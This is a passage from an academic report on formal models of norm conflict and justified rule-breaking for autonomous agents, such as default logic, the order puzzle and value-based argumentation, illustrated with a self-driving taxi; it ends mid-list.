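A single ranking may not suit every situation. Hansen, in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* (2007), mentions that an officer in the field may be able to override a superior's command when something unexpected happens. Similarly, speeding to help a patient may be right on a clear day but is likely to kill someone in fog. Horty, in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), handles such cases by letting the agent use defaults to set the priorities.

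| Default | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | The taxi is in a 50 km/h zone | It keeps to the limit |
| d2 | The passenger has an emergency | It does not keep to the limit |
| d3 | None needed | d1 < d2 |
| d4 | There is fog | d2 < d1 |

The facts in W now include d3 < d4, so the rule about fog prevails over the usual ranking. They also include two general truths about priority: nothing has priority over itself, and if a < b and b < c, then a < c. Therefore, two defaults can't each have priority over the other. To test a scenario, the agent works out which ranking the facts and the scenario's conclusions establish, then applies the usual definitions with that ranking.

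On a clear day, the only proper scenario contains d2 and d3. The emergency has priority, so the taxi speeds. In fog, the only proper scenario contains d1 and d4. The speed limit has priority, so the taxi obeys it.

The scenario with d2 and d3 fails in fog because d4 defeats d3. This defeat depends on testing for conflict relative to the facts, because the conclusions "d1 < d2" and "d2 < d1" contradict each other only given the general truths about priority. If the definition of defeat ignored those truths, d4 would not defeat d3, and there would be a second proper scenario in which the taxi speeds through the fog.

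A designer could also make the ranking of d3 and d4 depend on further defaults. But the agent must take some rankings as given, and somebody has to supply them.

### Exclusion below a threshold

The same article uses priorities to represent exclusionary reasons. It adds a threshold t to the ordering and defines "triggered" more strictly, so that a default must have an established premise and must not rank below t. To exclude a default d, the agent uses another default whose conclusion is d < t. Suppose that under default d5, a passenger's lateness is a reason to speed, and that under d6, being in a 50 km/h zone is a reason to conclude that d5 < t. In the zone, the passenger's lateness is then not a reason to speed.

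Exclusion of this kind can be selective. For example, lateness may also support phoning ahead, a separate default that d6 does not exclude. Adams made the same point with the example of a suffering animal beside the highway.

The exclusion is only a default, so a stronger default can defeat it. In Kiesewetter's example, the $100 for ignoring other people's welfare should not exclude the reason to save a drowning child. Horty's theory can accommodate this with a higher-priority default that keeps the child's welfare above the threshold. We write that default only because we have already compared the $100 with the child's life, but we can make this comparison once, when ranking the rules, instead of repeating it for each choice.

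The theory also helps with Kiesewetter's complaint that Raz's definition of an undefeated reason is circular. A proper scenario is defined by a condition that refers to the scenario itself, but the condition is clear because anyone can check whether a candidate set equals the set of its own binding defaults. The drawback is that several sets, or none, may meet the condition.

A low priority may not capture what Raz meant by exclusion. Colin's promise excluded his wish to write a book, however strong that wish was. Suppose the wish would otherwise have priority over his son's interests. The promise must then reverse their ranking, because it has to push the wish below the threshold while the interests stay above it. But Raz holds that the book matters as much to Colin as it did before. In Horty's 2012 book, an agent can instead conclude directly that a default is excluded, without changing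 its rank.

Even then, the excluded default is not triggered, so its premise isn't a reason at all. That makes Colin's book look like Sarah's promise under coercion. For Raz, however, an excluded reason is still a reason. Default logic also deals only with the conclusions that reasons support, while Raz's exclusion concerns the reasons an agent acts on. Exclusion in default logic is closer to Adams's version, in which an excluded reason doesn't count towards justifying a choice.

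A designer may care less about fidelity to Raz than about a practical danger that Thomason notes: an agent that refuses to rely on weak defaults may believe things that a less cautious agent would reject. Suppose the taxi has a weak default to disregard its camera when the lens sensor reports dirt. If the taxi ignores weak defaults, it will go on trusting the camera despite the report.

### The order puzzle

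So far, each conflict has been between defaults that the facts trigger directly. Priorities are harder to apply when obeying one norm triggers another. The standard example is the order puzzle, in the version that Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, analyse. It is winter, and Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers:

- The Captain, who has the lowest rank, orders him to turn the heating on in winter.
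- The Major orders him to keep the window shut in winter.
- The Colonel, who has the highest rank, orders him to open the window whenever the heating is on.

If O'Reilly turns the heating on, he will then break either the Major's order or the Colonel's. Liao and colleagues compare three procedures for deciding what he ought to do.

Greedy repeatedly takes the highest-ranking order whose condition already holds and adds its demand, unless this would cause a contradiction. At first, only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply. The Major outranks the Captain, so Greedy first adds the Major's demand that the window be shut, then the Captain's demand that the heating be on. The Colonel's order now applies, but it contradicts the Major's, so Greedy leaves it out. O'Reilly must turn the heating on and keep the window shut.

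Reduction starts with a guess about the final result. It finds every order whose condition would hold if the guess were right, deletes the conditions and runs Greedy on the demands that remain. If Greedy returns the guess, the guess is an answer. Suppose the guess is that the heating is on and the window is open. All three orders then apply. Greedy adds the Colonel's demand for an open window, skips the Major's demand for a shut one and adds the Captain's demand for heating, so it returns the guess. If the guess is that the heating is on and the window is shut, the same three orders apply and Greedy again returns an open window, so this guess fails. Under Reduction, O'Reilly must turn the heating on and open the window. Horty's proper scenarios give the same answer, because the Captain's order triggers the Colonel's, which defeats the Major's.

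Optimization goes down the ranking and keeps each order that O'Reilly can obey together with those already kept. It keeps the Colonel's order and then the Major's, since he can obey both by leaving the heating off. It drops the Captain's because he can't obey all three. O'Reilly is therefore obligated to keep the window shut. He has no obligation to leave the heating off, since nobody ordered that, but he must do so to obey both senior officers.

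| Procedure | What O'Reilly must do | Order he breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Turn the heating on and keep the window shut | The Colonel's |
| Reduction | Turn the heating on and open the window | The Major's |
| Optimization | Keep the window shut | The Captain's, if he leaves the heating off |

Hansen gives an example with the same structure but more familiar stakes. Your mother, whose wishes matter most, tells you not to drive if you drink. Your best friend tells you to drive if you go to the party, and an acquaintance tells you to have a drink if you go. You go to the party. According to Greedy, you should drink and drive. According to Reduction, you should drink and not drive. According to Optimization, you should drive, which you can do without disobeying your mother if you skip the drink. Hansen thinks this is clearly what you ought to do.

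### The case for each answer

Greedy takes little computation. Liao and colleagues note that the other two procedures can be slow for large sets of norms, at least when a program computes them through formal argumentation. Greedy also handles norms that begin to apply only after another norm is accepted, which a method that considers only the norms triggered at the start would miss. In another of Hansen's examples, your job requires you to go out, your mother tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, and your friends, who matter least here, don't want you to wear one. At the start, only the demands from your job and your friends apply, so the simpler method sends you out without a scarf. Under Greedy, accepting the demand to go out triggers your mother's order, which takes priority over your friends' demand, so you wear the scarf.

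But in the order puzzle, if O'Reilly follows Greedy, he disobeys the Colonel to obey two officers of lower rank. Greedy's result is also unstable. Once he has turned the heating on, he can run Greedy again with that fact added. The procedure then starts with the Colonel's order, and the result is that he should open the window, so he can't follow the original advice without ignoring the updated advice.

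Horty defends Reduction's answer with an argument about courts martial, which Hansen quotes. A soldier who disobeys an order will be court-martialled unless obeying it would have involved disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If O'Reilly turns the heating on and opens the window, he has disobeyed only the Major, and he has an excuse (in the terms used here, a justification) because keeping the window shut would have meant disobeying the Colonel. If he leaves the heating off, he has disobeyed the Captain, and he seems to have no defence under Horty's principle, since turning the heating on doesn't break anyone's order.

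Hansen accepts the principle but disagrees about how it applies. At the start, O'Reilly can obey both the Major and the Colonel. He has to disobey one of them only after he has obeyed the Captain. Hansen argues that if obeying a junior officer forces you to violate a senior officer's order, then obeying the junior officer does "involve" that violation. O'Reilly may therefore disobey only the Captain's order.

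Hansen also objects that, under Reduction, a low-ranking request can cancel an obligation to someone more important. In another version of the scarf example, a doctor's order to wear a scarf if you go out ranks highest, your friends' wish that you don't wear one comes next, and your sister's wish that you go out ranks lowest. Without your sister's wish, you ought not to wear a scarf. With it, Reduction tells you to go out and wear one. The same happens to O'Reilly, who would have to keep the window shut if the Captain had given no order. Hansen finds it hard to explain why adding a lower-ranking demand should have this effect if the ranking is serious. He compares this to the case of a pacifist who must fight if attacked. If a friend asks the pacifist to provoke a man into attacking, he shouldn't do it and then plead self-defence. This resembles the case of the woman who left her coffee machine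 on so that she would have a duty to leave the party.

Whether O'Reilly disobeys the Major by opening the window depends on what the Major meant. Hansen describes a trainee at a factory where a sign from the director says to press the red button if a light flashes. The foreman tells the trainee never to press the button, and a colleague suggests making the light flash for fun. The trainee might reason that the foreman can't have meant to contradict the director, so pressing the button is fine when the light is flashing. Hansen thinks the trainee would probably lose the job. But if the flashing light is an exception to the foreman's order, pressing the button breaks neither order. If the Major's order has a similar exception for heated rooms, O'Reilly can turn the heating on, open the window and obey everyone. Without that exception, opening the window violates the Major's order, and O'Reilly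 could have avoided doing so.

The same structure can arise for a taxi. Suppose its dispatcher asks it to collect a critically ill patient. The speed limit ranks above the dispatcher's request, and a duty to drive fast with a critically ill patient on board ranks above the speed limit. Under Greedy, the taxi collects the patient and drives slowly, which is the worst of the three outcomes. Under Reduction, it collects the patient and speeds. Under Optimization, it has no duty to collect the patient, which is sensible if an ambulance is on its way but terrible if the taxi is the patient's only chance. A defender of Optimization can reply that in the second case, collecting the patient should rank above the speed limit. Optimization would then keep the duty to collect the patient and drop the speed limit. The procedure therefore works well only if the ranking reflects what is at stake in each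 case.

Another drawback of Optimization is that an agent can avoid violating conditional norms by avoiding their conditions. Hansen remarks that someone could be law-abiding by living alone on an island and never triggering any legal norm. Avoiding conditions in this way could be unfair to wheelchair users who book a taxi. Suppose a taxi must never stop in the bus lane, must stop at a dropped kerb if it collects a wheelchair user, and has a lower-ranking duty to collect whoever has booked it. If a wheelchair user books the taxi and the only dropped kerb is in the bus lane, Optimization keeps the first two rules and drops the duty to collect her. Greedy and Reduction would have the taxi collect her and break the rule about the kerb. Again, the designer could rank the duty to collect passengers higher, but would first have to notice the problem.

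Reduction can also fail to give any answer. Hansen's example involves a doctor, some friends and an aunt, in descending order of priority. The doctor says to wear a scarf if you go out, the friends ask you to go out without a scarf, and the aunt wants a letter. If you accept the friends' request, the doctor's order applies and defeats it. If you don't accept it, you are not going out, so the doctor's order doesn't apply and nothing defeats the request. Both guesses fail the test, and Horty's theory has no proper scenario either. The procedure therefore gives no usable advice, even about the unrelated letter to the aunt. Optimization drops the friends' request and keeps the letter.

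Reduction sometimes gives two answers even though every norm has its own rank. An example from Liao and colleagues can be adapted to a taxi at the end of its shift. In ascending order of priority, the taxi must go to the depot, it must stay away from the depot, it must charge if it is at the depot, and it must be at the depot if it charges. One answer is to stay away. The other is to go to the depot and charge, but this answer is circular, because the obligation to charge depends on being at the depot and the obligation to be at the depot depends on charging. Horty rules it out by requiring an agent to build its scenario up from the facts.

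All three procedures assume a complete ranking. When the designer has left some norms unranked, the agent can run the procedure on every complete ranking that respects the priorities it has, which is how Hansen handles such cases. A sceptical agent then accepts only the obligations that all the runs support. (Liao and colleagues also show how to reproduce each procedure in formal argumentation when the ranking is complete.)

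### Conditional obligations

Critics of Horty's approach argue that it works only for the simplest default theories and fails for conditional obligations. To find out what an agent ought to do given A, Horty adds A to the facts and looks at what the proper scenarios then support. In Chisholm's puzzle, adding the fact that the man stays at home correctly leads to the conclusion that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. But because the theory counts the facts themselves among its conclusions, it also implies that, given that he stays at home, he ought to stay at home.

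One reply is to keep the facts out of the output, as input/output logic does. Liao and colleagues regard this as the main difference between input/output logic and ordinary default logic. The fact that the man stays at home can then trigger norms without becoming an obligation. But an agent often needs the facts to work out what its obligations require. In an example of Hansen's, someone with a cold ought to stay in bed or wear a scarf. If she has a cold and is not in bed, we want to conclude that she ought to wear a scarf. If the facts are used only to trigger the norm, we can conclude only that she ought to stay in bed or wear a scarf.

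Hansen suggests that the odd obligations are harmless. If the rule is "if you hit someone, apologise", then in a logic that keeps the facts it follows that, given that you hit someone, you ought to hit him and apologise. No norm demands the hitting. The statement only describes what will be true if you meet every demand in that situation. This reply is acceptable for a logician who keeps norms and "ought" statements apart, but it works less well for a taxi that takes its instructions from the output, because the taxi has to identify which items on the list it is supposed to bring about.

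A more thorough repair puts the obligation inside the default. The rule "in a 50 km/h zone, the taxi keeps to the limit" becomes "in a 50 km/h zone, it is obligatory that the taxi keeps to the limit". This keeps facts and obligations separate, because the default's conclusion is about what ought to be the case. Horty's version allows deontic detachment, so Peter would owe John a receipt before John had paid. With the obligation inside the conclusion, John's duty to pay doesn't establish that he pays, so Peter doesn't owe the receipt until John has paid.

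The repair raises the question of how much default logic adds to the classical account, which defines "ought" by what is true in the best possible worlds. Horty (2014), in *Deontic Modals*, concedes that the classical account can handle conflicts and ranked norms. He argues that default logic is more promising for some conditional obligations and decisively better for reasoning about the priorities themselves, as the taxi has to do in fog. Cariani (2024), in *Anankastic Conditionals and the Default Theory of Reasons*, combines Horty's theory with a classical account to explain sentences such as "if you want to catch the nine o'clock train, you ought to take the bridge", where the condition states a goal and the obligation is a means to it. Such a sentence shouldn't imply that you ought to want to catch the train.

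## Arguing from the values a rule serves

A priority ranking determines which of two norms prevails but doesn't give the reason, which usually lies in what the norms are for. A speed limit protects people on and near the road, and an agent that knew this could ask whether obeying the limit would protect anyone now. The computer scientists Trevor Bench-Capon, Katie Atkinson and Sanjay Modgil have developed this idea into a method for deciding when and how to break a norm. The agent constructs arguments for and against each action, then accepts or rejects them according to the values that the actions promote.

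### Arguments that attack one another

The method uses a theory from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. An argumentation framework has two parts: a set of arguments, and a list of which arguments attack which. Suppose a taxi in a 50 km/h zone has three arguments:

- Obey: keep to 50, because that is the limit here.
- Speed: go faster than 50, because the passenger is having a heart attack.
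- Asleep: the passenger is not having a heart attack, because she has just told the remote assistant that she had only nodded off.

Obey and Speed attack each other, since the taxi can't do both. Asleep attacks Speed, and nothing attacks Asleep.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set is preferred if it is not part of any larger admissible set.

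The grounded set is more cautious. To find it, the agent accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers it has now rejected, and so on until nothing changes. Here it accepts Asleep, rejects Speed and accepts Obey, so the grounded set is Asleep and Obey, which is also the only preferred set.

Before the passenger answered, the taxi had only the arguments Obey and Speed. Each defended itself by attacking the other, so each formed its own preferred set. The grounded set was empty because each argument had an attacker. Bench-Capon and Atkinson explain in *Abstract Argumentation and Values* that an argument is tenable if it belongs to at least one preferred set, and that we must accept it if it belongs to all of them. Obey and Speed were each in only one, so both were merely tenable and the taxi was in the same deadlock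 as with two proper scenarios.

### Weakest link and last link

Priorities between norms can break the deadlock. Liao and colleagues treat an argument as a chain of norms that starts from the facts. One argument attacks another if it contradicts any conclusion along the other's chain, but the attack counts as a defeat only if the attacking argument is at least as strong as the other. The agent then uses defeats instead of attacks to look for acceptable sets of arguments.

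This requires a way to derive a chain's strength from the ranks of its norms. The last-link principle uses the rank of the final norm. The weakest-link principle uses the lowest rank among the norms, ignoring any norms that both chains share.

A dispatcher asks a taxi to collect a critically ill patient. The dispatcher's request has rank 1, the speed limit has rank 2, and the duty to drive fast with such a patient on board has rank 3. The argument for driving fast uses the request (rank 1) and then the duty (rank 3), while the argument for keeping to the limit uses only the speed limit (rank 2). The argument for driving fast wins 3 to 2 under last link but loses 1 to 2 under weakest link.

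These are the answers that Reduction and Greedy gave. Liao and colleagues prove that, when every norm has its own rank, weakest link always gives the same results as Greedy, and last link the same results as Reduction. The proofs use stable sets, which are sets of arguments that do not conflict with one another and that defeat every argument outside the set. Some frameworks have no stable set, and Reduction then gives no answer. The order puzzle has the same structure as the taxi's case, so the dispute over whether Corporal O'Reilly should open the window is also a dispute over how to measure the strength of an argument.

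Optimization requires the weakest link principle and some extra defeats. When the argument for keeping to the speed limit defeats the argument for driving fast, it must also defeat the second argument's first step, collecting the patient. Otherwise the taxi would collect the patient and drive slowly. If two conflicting arguments have the same weakest norm, Liao and colleagues add a dummy argument that defeats both. Suppose a dispatcher sends a taxi to a street where one sign requires it to stop and another forbids stopping, and both signs outrank the dispatcher. The dummy argument then removes the taxi's duty to go there.

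### How values decide whether an attack succeeds

In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon ranks arguments by the social values they advance. In many disagreements about what to do, nobody can prove the other side wrong, so an argument can at most persuade. Whether it persuades depends on its audience, an idea Bench-Capon takes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman. In the formal theory, an audience is an ordering of values. An attack fails if the audience prefers the value of the attacked argument to the value of its attacker, and succeeds otherwise.

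Suppose Obey promotes road safety and Speed promotes the passenger's health. For a taxi that ranks health above safety, Obey's attack on Speed fails and Speed's attack on Obey succeeds, so the taxi speeds. A taxi that ranks safety above health obeys. Arguments about facts, such as Asleep, have the value "truth", which every audience ranks first because we can't choose what is true, as we can choose what to value. Once the passenger says she was asleep, both taxis obey.

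Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, give a scheme, or template, for constructing such arguments. They adapted it from the philosopher Douglas Walton:

1. In circumstances R,
2. the agent should do action A,
3. because A will lead to new circumstances S,
4. which will achieve goal G,
5. which will promote value V.

For example, a taxi carrying a heart-attack patient is 10 km from a hospital (R). It should drive at 80 km/h (A), because it will then arrive in seven and a half minutes instead of twelve (S), so that doctors can treat her in time (G), which promotes the value of life (V). A negative version of the scheme recommends an action because it avoids circumstances that would demote a value. For instance, the taxi should keep to 50 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

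Walton's scheme has a single goal, while this one has S, G and V, which shows more clearly where an argument can fail. For example, the taxi may arrive sooner, as promised, but the hospital may have no heart specialist on duty.

Seventeen critical questions go with the scheme, and an unfavourable answer to any of them attacks the argument.

| Subject | Critical questions | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
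| The steps of the argument | Are the circumstances as believed? Will the action have these consequences? Will they achieve the goal? Does the goal promote the value? | The passenger is asleep |
| Alternatives | Is there another way to reach the same consequences, the same goal or the same value? | An ambulance is round the corner |
| Side effects | Does the action also demote this value? Does it demote another one? Does it promote another one? Does it rule out an action that would promote another one? | Speeding endangers cyclists |
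| Possibility | Are the circumstances possible? The action? The consequences? The goal? | The road ahead is jammed |
| The value | Is it a legitimate value? | The passenger enjoys frightening people |
| Other agents | Will the others do their part? | Drivers may not move aside |

### Hal and Carla

Atkinson and Bench-Capon generate the arguments systematically from a transition system, which is a map of the possible states of affairs and the joint actions that lead from one to another. The actions are joint because the result depends on what everyone involved does. Labels on each transition show which values it promotes, demotes or leaves unchanged. Every promotion supports an argument for taking part in the joint action, and every demotion supports an argument against it.

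They apply the method to a well-known legal puzzle. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he takes Carla's from her house without permission. Carla doesn't need it yet, but she will die later if Hal takes it and nobody replaces it. The model records whether each of them has insulin, has money and is alive. Its two values are life and freedom, and a person loses freedom by running out of money. Hal's decision depends on who has money and how he ranks the values.

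| Who has money | Hal should take the insulin if he ranks | Hal should compensate Carla if he ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | His life above hers | Never, because he can't |
| Carla only | His life above her freedom | Never, because he can't |
| Hal only | His life above her freedom | Her life above his freedom |
| Both | His life above her freedom | Her freedom above his |

Suppose Hal ranks life above freedom and counts Carla's interests equally with his own. If he knew all the facts, he would take the insulin unless neither of them had money, and he would have to compensate her if he had money and she didn't. But he doesn't know whether Carla has money. If he has money, he should take the insulin and pay, which is acceptable whether or not she could have replaced it. If he has none, taking the insulin is right if Carla can buy more and wrong if she can't. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call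 it excusable in that case. Anyone who insisted that he leave the insulin, even when Carla could replace it, would be ranking her money at least as high as his life.

The legal scholar Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. George Christie, another legal scholar, replied that a penniless Hal would be justified in taking it without paying, so a richer Hal can't be obliged to pay either. In the model, Hal's money matters because it gives him a way to save both lives, so the model supports Coleman.

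It is less useful for deciding whether Hal should obey the law, because breaking into a house doesn't demote any value in the model. Hal's obligation to stay out therefore doesn't affect his decision. The activist's table of weights similarly left out the obligation to the platform. A designer who thinks obligations matter in themselves would have to add a value for them, such as respect for other people's property.

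### Passing an obstacle on the wrong side of the road

*Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) uses the method to decide when a driver should break the British rule of keeping left. The rule prevents collisions, so it serves safety and progress (drivers getting where they are going). In the paper's example, something stationary blocks a driver's lane and a car is coming the other way. Both cars can stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions.

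| Your action | The other driver's action | What it does to the values |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Any | You hit the obstacle, which demotes your safety and progress |
| Stop | Any | Demotes your progress |
| Change lane | Continue or slow down | A head-on collision demotes the safety and progress of both drivers |
| Change lane | Stop | Demotes the other driver's progress |
| Change lane | Change lane | Demotes the other driver's safety and progress |
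| Change lane | Mount the pavement | May demote pedestrians' safety |
| Mount the pavement | Any | May demote pedestrians' safety |

If you continue, slow down or stop, you obey the rule. But each of these hinders your progress, which is one of the values the rule exists to promote, so you have a reason to consider breaking it.

There are two ways to break the rule. Mounting the pavement puts pedestrians at risk. Changing lane works well if the other driver stops, since this delays them only briefly, but it causes a head-on collision if they don't. This is the critical question about whether other agents will do their part, and the answer is uncertain. A driver who ranks safety above progress should therefore stop and wait.

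Now suppose that no car is coming. Waiting still demotes your progress, and mounting the pavement could still hurt a pedestrian, but changing lane doesn't demote any value. You should therefore break the rule by changing lane, although under the same ordering you should obey when a car is coming. The verdict changes because the consequences do, so the designer doesn't need a special rule like the one that reverses the priorities in fog in Horty's default logic.

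Bench-Capon and Modgil's *When and How to Violate Norms* counts any departure from the main rule as a violation, even if the law has an exception for it. In this report's sense, though, crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle is not a violation if the traffic code allows it. The paper's reasoning is still useful because it explains why the code should have that exception.

The method compares values only by rank, ignoring how much an action promotes or demotes a value and how likely it is to do so. Changing lane carries a small risk to safety even when the road looks empty, so a taxi that strictly ranked safety above progress would wait behind a parked car for ever. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest calculating expected values when the other driver's behaviour is uncertain, and they leave degrees of promotion to later work. But calculating expected values requires numbers, which the ordering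 was supposed to make unnecessary.

This problem is worse for the emergency taxi. Speeding may save the passenger's life, but it may also kill a pedestrian. If the taxi values everyone's life equally, the arguments for speeding and for obeying defeat each other, and there are again two preferred sets. This holds even if the passenger is very likely to die without quick treatment and the chance of killing someone is tiny.

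Bench-Capon and Modgil's main claim for the method is that it can deal with situations nobody foresaw. They give the example of bollards that keep vehicles out of a park to protect the people in it. If someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, which defeats their purpose. An agent that knew the purpose would let the ambulance in. However, an agent can reason only about consequences that its transition system contains, so a taxi with no information about ambulances would never consider driving to meet one. The designer no longer has to foresee every exception to every rule, but still has to foresee which facts will matter. This is probably easier, because a single fact, such as that fast cars need longer to stop, is relevant to many rules.

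### Arguments that attack attacks

An agent would waste time if it reasoned about values at every junction. Bench-Capon and Modgil follow the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that wise people reason carefully about a hard case once and then turn the conclusion into a principle for similar cases. Norms and their exceptions store the results of earlier reasoning about values, with the exceptions covering unusual cases.

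*Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2019) represents norms and exceptions by allowing an argument to attack an attack. It illustrates this with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, the argument for working is that it provides food for the winter and so protects life, while the argument for playing is that it promotes pleasure. These two arguments attack each other. A third argument, that life matters more than pleasure, attacks the attack on the argument for working.

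The third argument, the preference for life, does not attack the argument for playing directly. Suppose a flood destroys the fields, so that work would be pointless. The argument for working then fails, and the argument for playing becomes acceptable again. If the third argument had attacked the argument for playing directly, the argument for playing would have stayed defeated even with no reason left to work.

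Once a society adopts the norm that everyone must work in summer, the norm attacks the argument for playing. In a taxi's case, the speed limit attacks the argument for speeding. Other arguments can respond to the norm in three ways:

- A permission attacks only the norm's attack. If the code exempts ambulances, an ambulance may speed or not, as its driver thinks best.
- A contrary duty attacks the norm's attack and also the argument for doing what the norm requires. An ambulance with a dying patient might then be obliged to exceed 50.
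- A justified violation requires an argument that defeats the norm itself. A taxi with no exemption would need one to speed for its passenger.

Permissions and contrary duties work as exceptions, because the norm remains undefeated and nobody violates it. A justified violation is harder to represent. Bench-Capon and Modgil say the agent violates the defeated norm and has an argument that justifies this. But a defeated norm is not among the accepted arguments, so the drowning problem returns, and the agent again needs a separate record of the norms that applied.

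Extended frameworks are good at tracking how exceptions accumulate. Bench-Capon and Modgil use the Fourth Amendment to the US constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches:

1. The amendment attacks the argument that police should search in order to enforce the law. A warrant attacks this attack, so police with a warrant may search.
2. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a car without a warrant, because they had good grounds for suspicion and the car could have left the area before they obtained one. This "automobile exception" also attacks the amendment's attack.
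3. If the police have time to get a warrant, that fact attacks the automobile exception.
4. Later cases held that people expect less privacy in a car, because the police may stop and inspect it under traffic law. This blocks the attack in step 3, so the exception applies even when there is time to get a warrant.
5. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the car was in the suspect's own driveway. On private land, the argument about lower expectations of privacy fails, so the police need a warrant if they can get one.

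Each decision adds an argument or an attack and leaves the earlier ones in place. Someone who wrote the same law as a single rule would have to revise its conditions after every case. The framework also keeps the reason for each exception, which helps when a new kind of vehicle appears. In *California v. Carney* (1985), for example, the justices disagreed about whether a motor home was more like a car or a home. The majority held that people using a motor home as a vehicle can expect only the privacy of a vehicle.

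### Which orderings are acceptable

In the fable, the grasshopper has no food when winter comes and asks the ant for some. An ant that ranks justice above mercy refuses and lets the grasshopper die because the grasshopper chose not to work, while an ant that ranks mercy higher shares its food and saves the grasshopper's life. The two ants decide differently even though they agree on all the facts and neither makes a mistake in reasoning.

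The choice of labels matters as much as the ordering, because whoever writes the labels can decide the outcome in advance if agents can't dispute them. The ant looks selfish if the transition system labels its refusal as promoting its own pleasure, but principled if the label is justice. A taxi company could similarly label speeding for late passengers as "keeping promises" instead of "saving time". *Arguments About Values* (Verheij, 2013) proposes a formal language in which agents can also argue about which values an action promotes.

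Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish several orderings of life and freedom by how an agent treats other people, all of which put each person's life above that person's own freedom. A self-interested Hal puts his life above Carla's life and his freedom above her freedom, but still puts her life above his freedom. A selfish Hal puts both his life and his freedom above her life. A noble Hal puts her life first, then his life, then her freedom and then his own. They hold that an action is not morally permissible if only the selfish ordering supports it, so an agent may favour itself when the interests at stake are equally important, but may not put its own minor interest above someone else's major one. This test rules out a taxi endangering pedestrians to get its passenger to a meeting on time, but not a taxi favouring its passenger's life over a pedestrian's, which many pedestrians would object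 to.

Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that designers look for acceptable orderings of values in the decisions of a society's courts and in the stories it tells to teach morals. But a society's ordering may be unjust. Their 2017 paper describes a feudal society that ranks culture above physical pleasure. Landowners pursue culture while tenants work to feed them, and the society teaches the tenants to value deference so that they don't rebel. An agent that adopted this ordering would help keep the tenants subordinate. Bench-Capon and Modgil also mention Gandhi and Mandela as people who broke laws when the authorities did not agree that they were justified in doing so.

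In their 2019 paper, they therefore look for a basis in needs that all people share. They use the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, in which survival is more basic than the pleasure of play. This gives a reason to reject the way people who prefer a short and merry life order their values. The hierarchy helps much less when one person's survival conflicts with another's, as in the emergency taxi case.

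These tests can leave several acceptable orderings. Bench-Capon and Modgil suspect that some diversity among agents is useful because it lets them take on different social roles. Diversity is less useful on the road, where a driver who pulls out round an obstacle relies on the oncoming driver to put safety before progress. The driver can count on this more easily if every taxi has the same ordering.

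### Choosing beforehand and judging afterwards

Courts are an awkward source for an agent's values because judges and agents make different decisions. Ceci and Bianculli, in *Beyond the Digital Judge* (2025), distinguish compliance checking, in which someone judges a past action against the law, from a compliance choice, in which an agent decides what to do. They argue that research on legal reasoning has focused on judges and paid too little attention to why an agent would break the law.

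An agent deciding whether to obey a rule doesn't know how things will turn out. It may consider the law, its own values and goals, and the risk of punishment. For example, if the fine for riding a bus without a ticket is €10 and the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is €1. Someone who cares only about money will buy a ticket only if it costs less than €1. Ceci and Bianculli think a similar calculation influenced a cryptocurrency firm that knowingly handled payments for sanctioned groups, including ransomware hackers, and later received a large fine.

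Such a calculation can't explain their other case. A doctor helped patients die in a country where this was a crime unless the only purpose was to relieve pain. He took no payment. After several acquittals, he gave a lethal injection himself and publicly admitted it, because he wanted a court to declare such acts lawful. The court convicted him of second-degree murder.

Ceci and Bianculli represent the doctor's choice and his trial as two separate sets of arguments. Before the act, his wish to avoid prison conflicted with his wish to help patients and make a public statement. At the trial, the question was whether causing death to relieve pain is murder. They assign the value "personal freedom" both to the argument for avoiding prison and to the argument that the act was lawful, so the same value counted against the act beforehand and in favour of it afterwards. This is partly because the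 label covers two people's freedom, the doctor's in the first argument and presumably the patient's in the second. Atkinson and Bench-Capon avoid this ambiguity by recording which person each value belongs to.

What people say in court may be a poor guide to why they acted. According to Ceci and Bianculli, people often choose an action first and then look for an interpretation of the law that permits it. An agent based only on the justifications given in court would therefore model how people defend their choices rather than how they make them.

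Ceci and Bianculli conclude that automated agents should consider values and legal restrictions in context, as a human would. They propose value-based argumentation that also considers the risk of enforcement, but do not build or test a system. Their account is more convincing as a description of people than as a design for taxis. A taxi that weighed the risk of enforcement as people do would drive faster wherever there were no cameras. If it also interpreted the law to suit its chosen speed, it could count almost any unwell passenger as a medical emergency. A designer can prevent this by making the taxi decide what counts as an emergency before it considers how much time it would save by speeding.

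## Choosing a whole course of action

So far the taxi has mostly chosen between single acts, such as speeding and keeping to 50. A trip to hospital is a series of acts, and the early ones can limit which norms the taxi can obey later. Suppose it must get a patient to hospital by three o'clock, and a norm requires it to keep a 20% battery reserve. If it stops to charge, it must speed to arrive by three. If it doesn't stop, it can arrive on time without speeding but will use up the reserve. It can also obey both norms and arrive late. A taxi that considers only its next act may stop to charge, since that obeys a norm with no immediate drawback, and then have to speed or be late.

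Some designs deal with such conflicts by ranking the agent's kinds of motive in advance. Others generate complete plans and score them.

### The order in which motives apply

BOID is a design for agents with four kinds of rule: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, proposed it for agents whose main problem is not how to reach a goal but which of many desires and obligations to act on. Obligations are motives that come from outside the agent, desires come from inside it, and intentions are the results of its earlier decisions. Every rule has a condition and a conclusion. The agent

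1. starts with its observations, which no rule can override,
2. applies each belief rule whose condition holds, unless the conclusion contradicts something it has already accepted,
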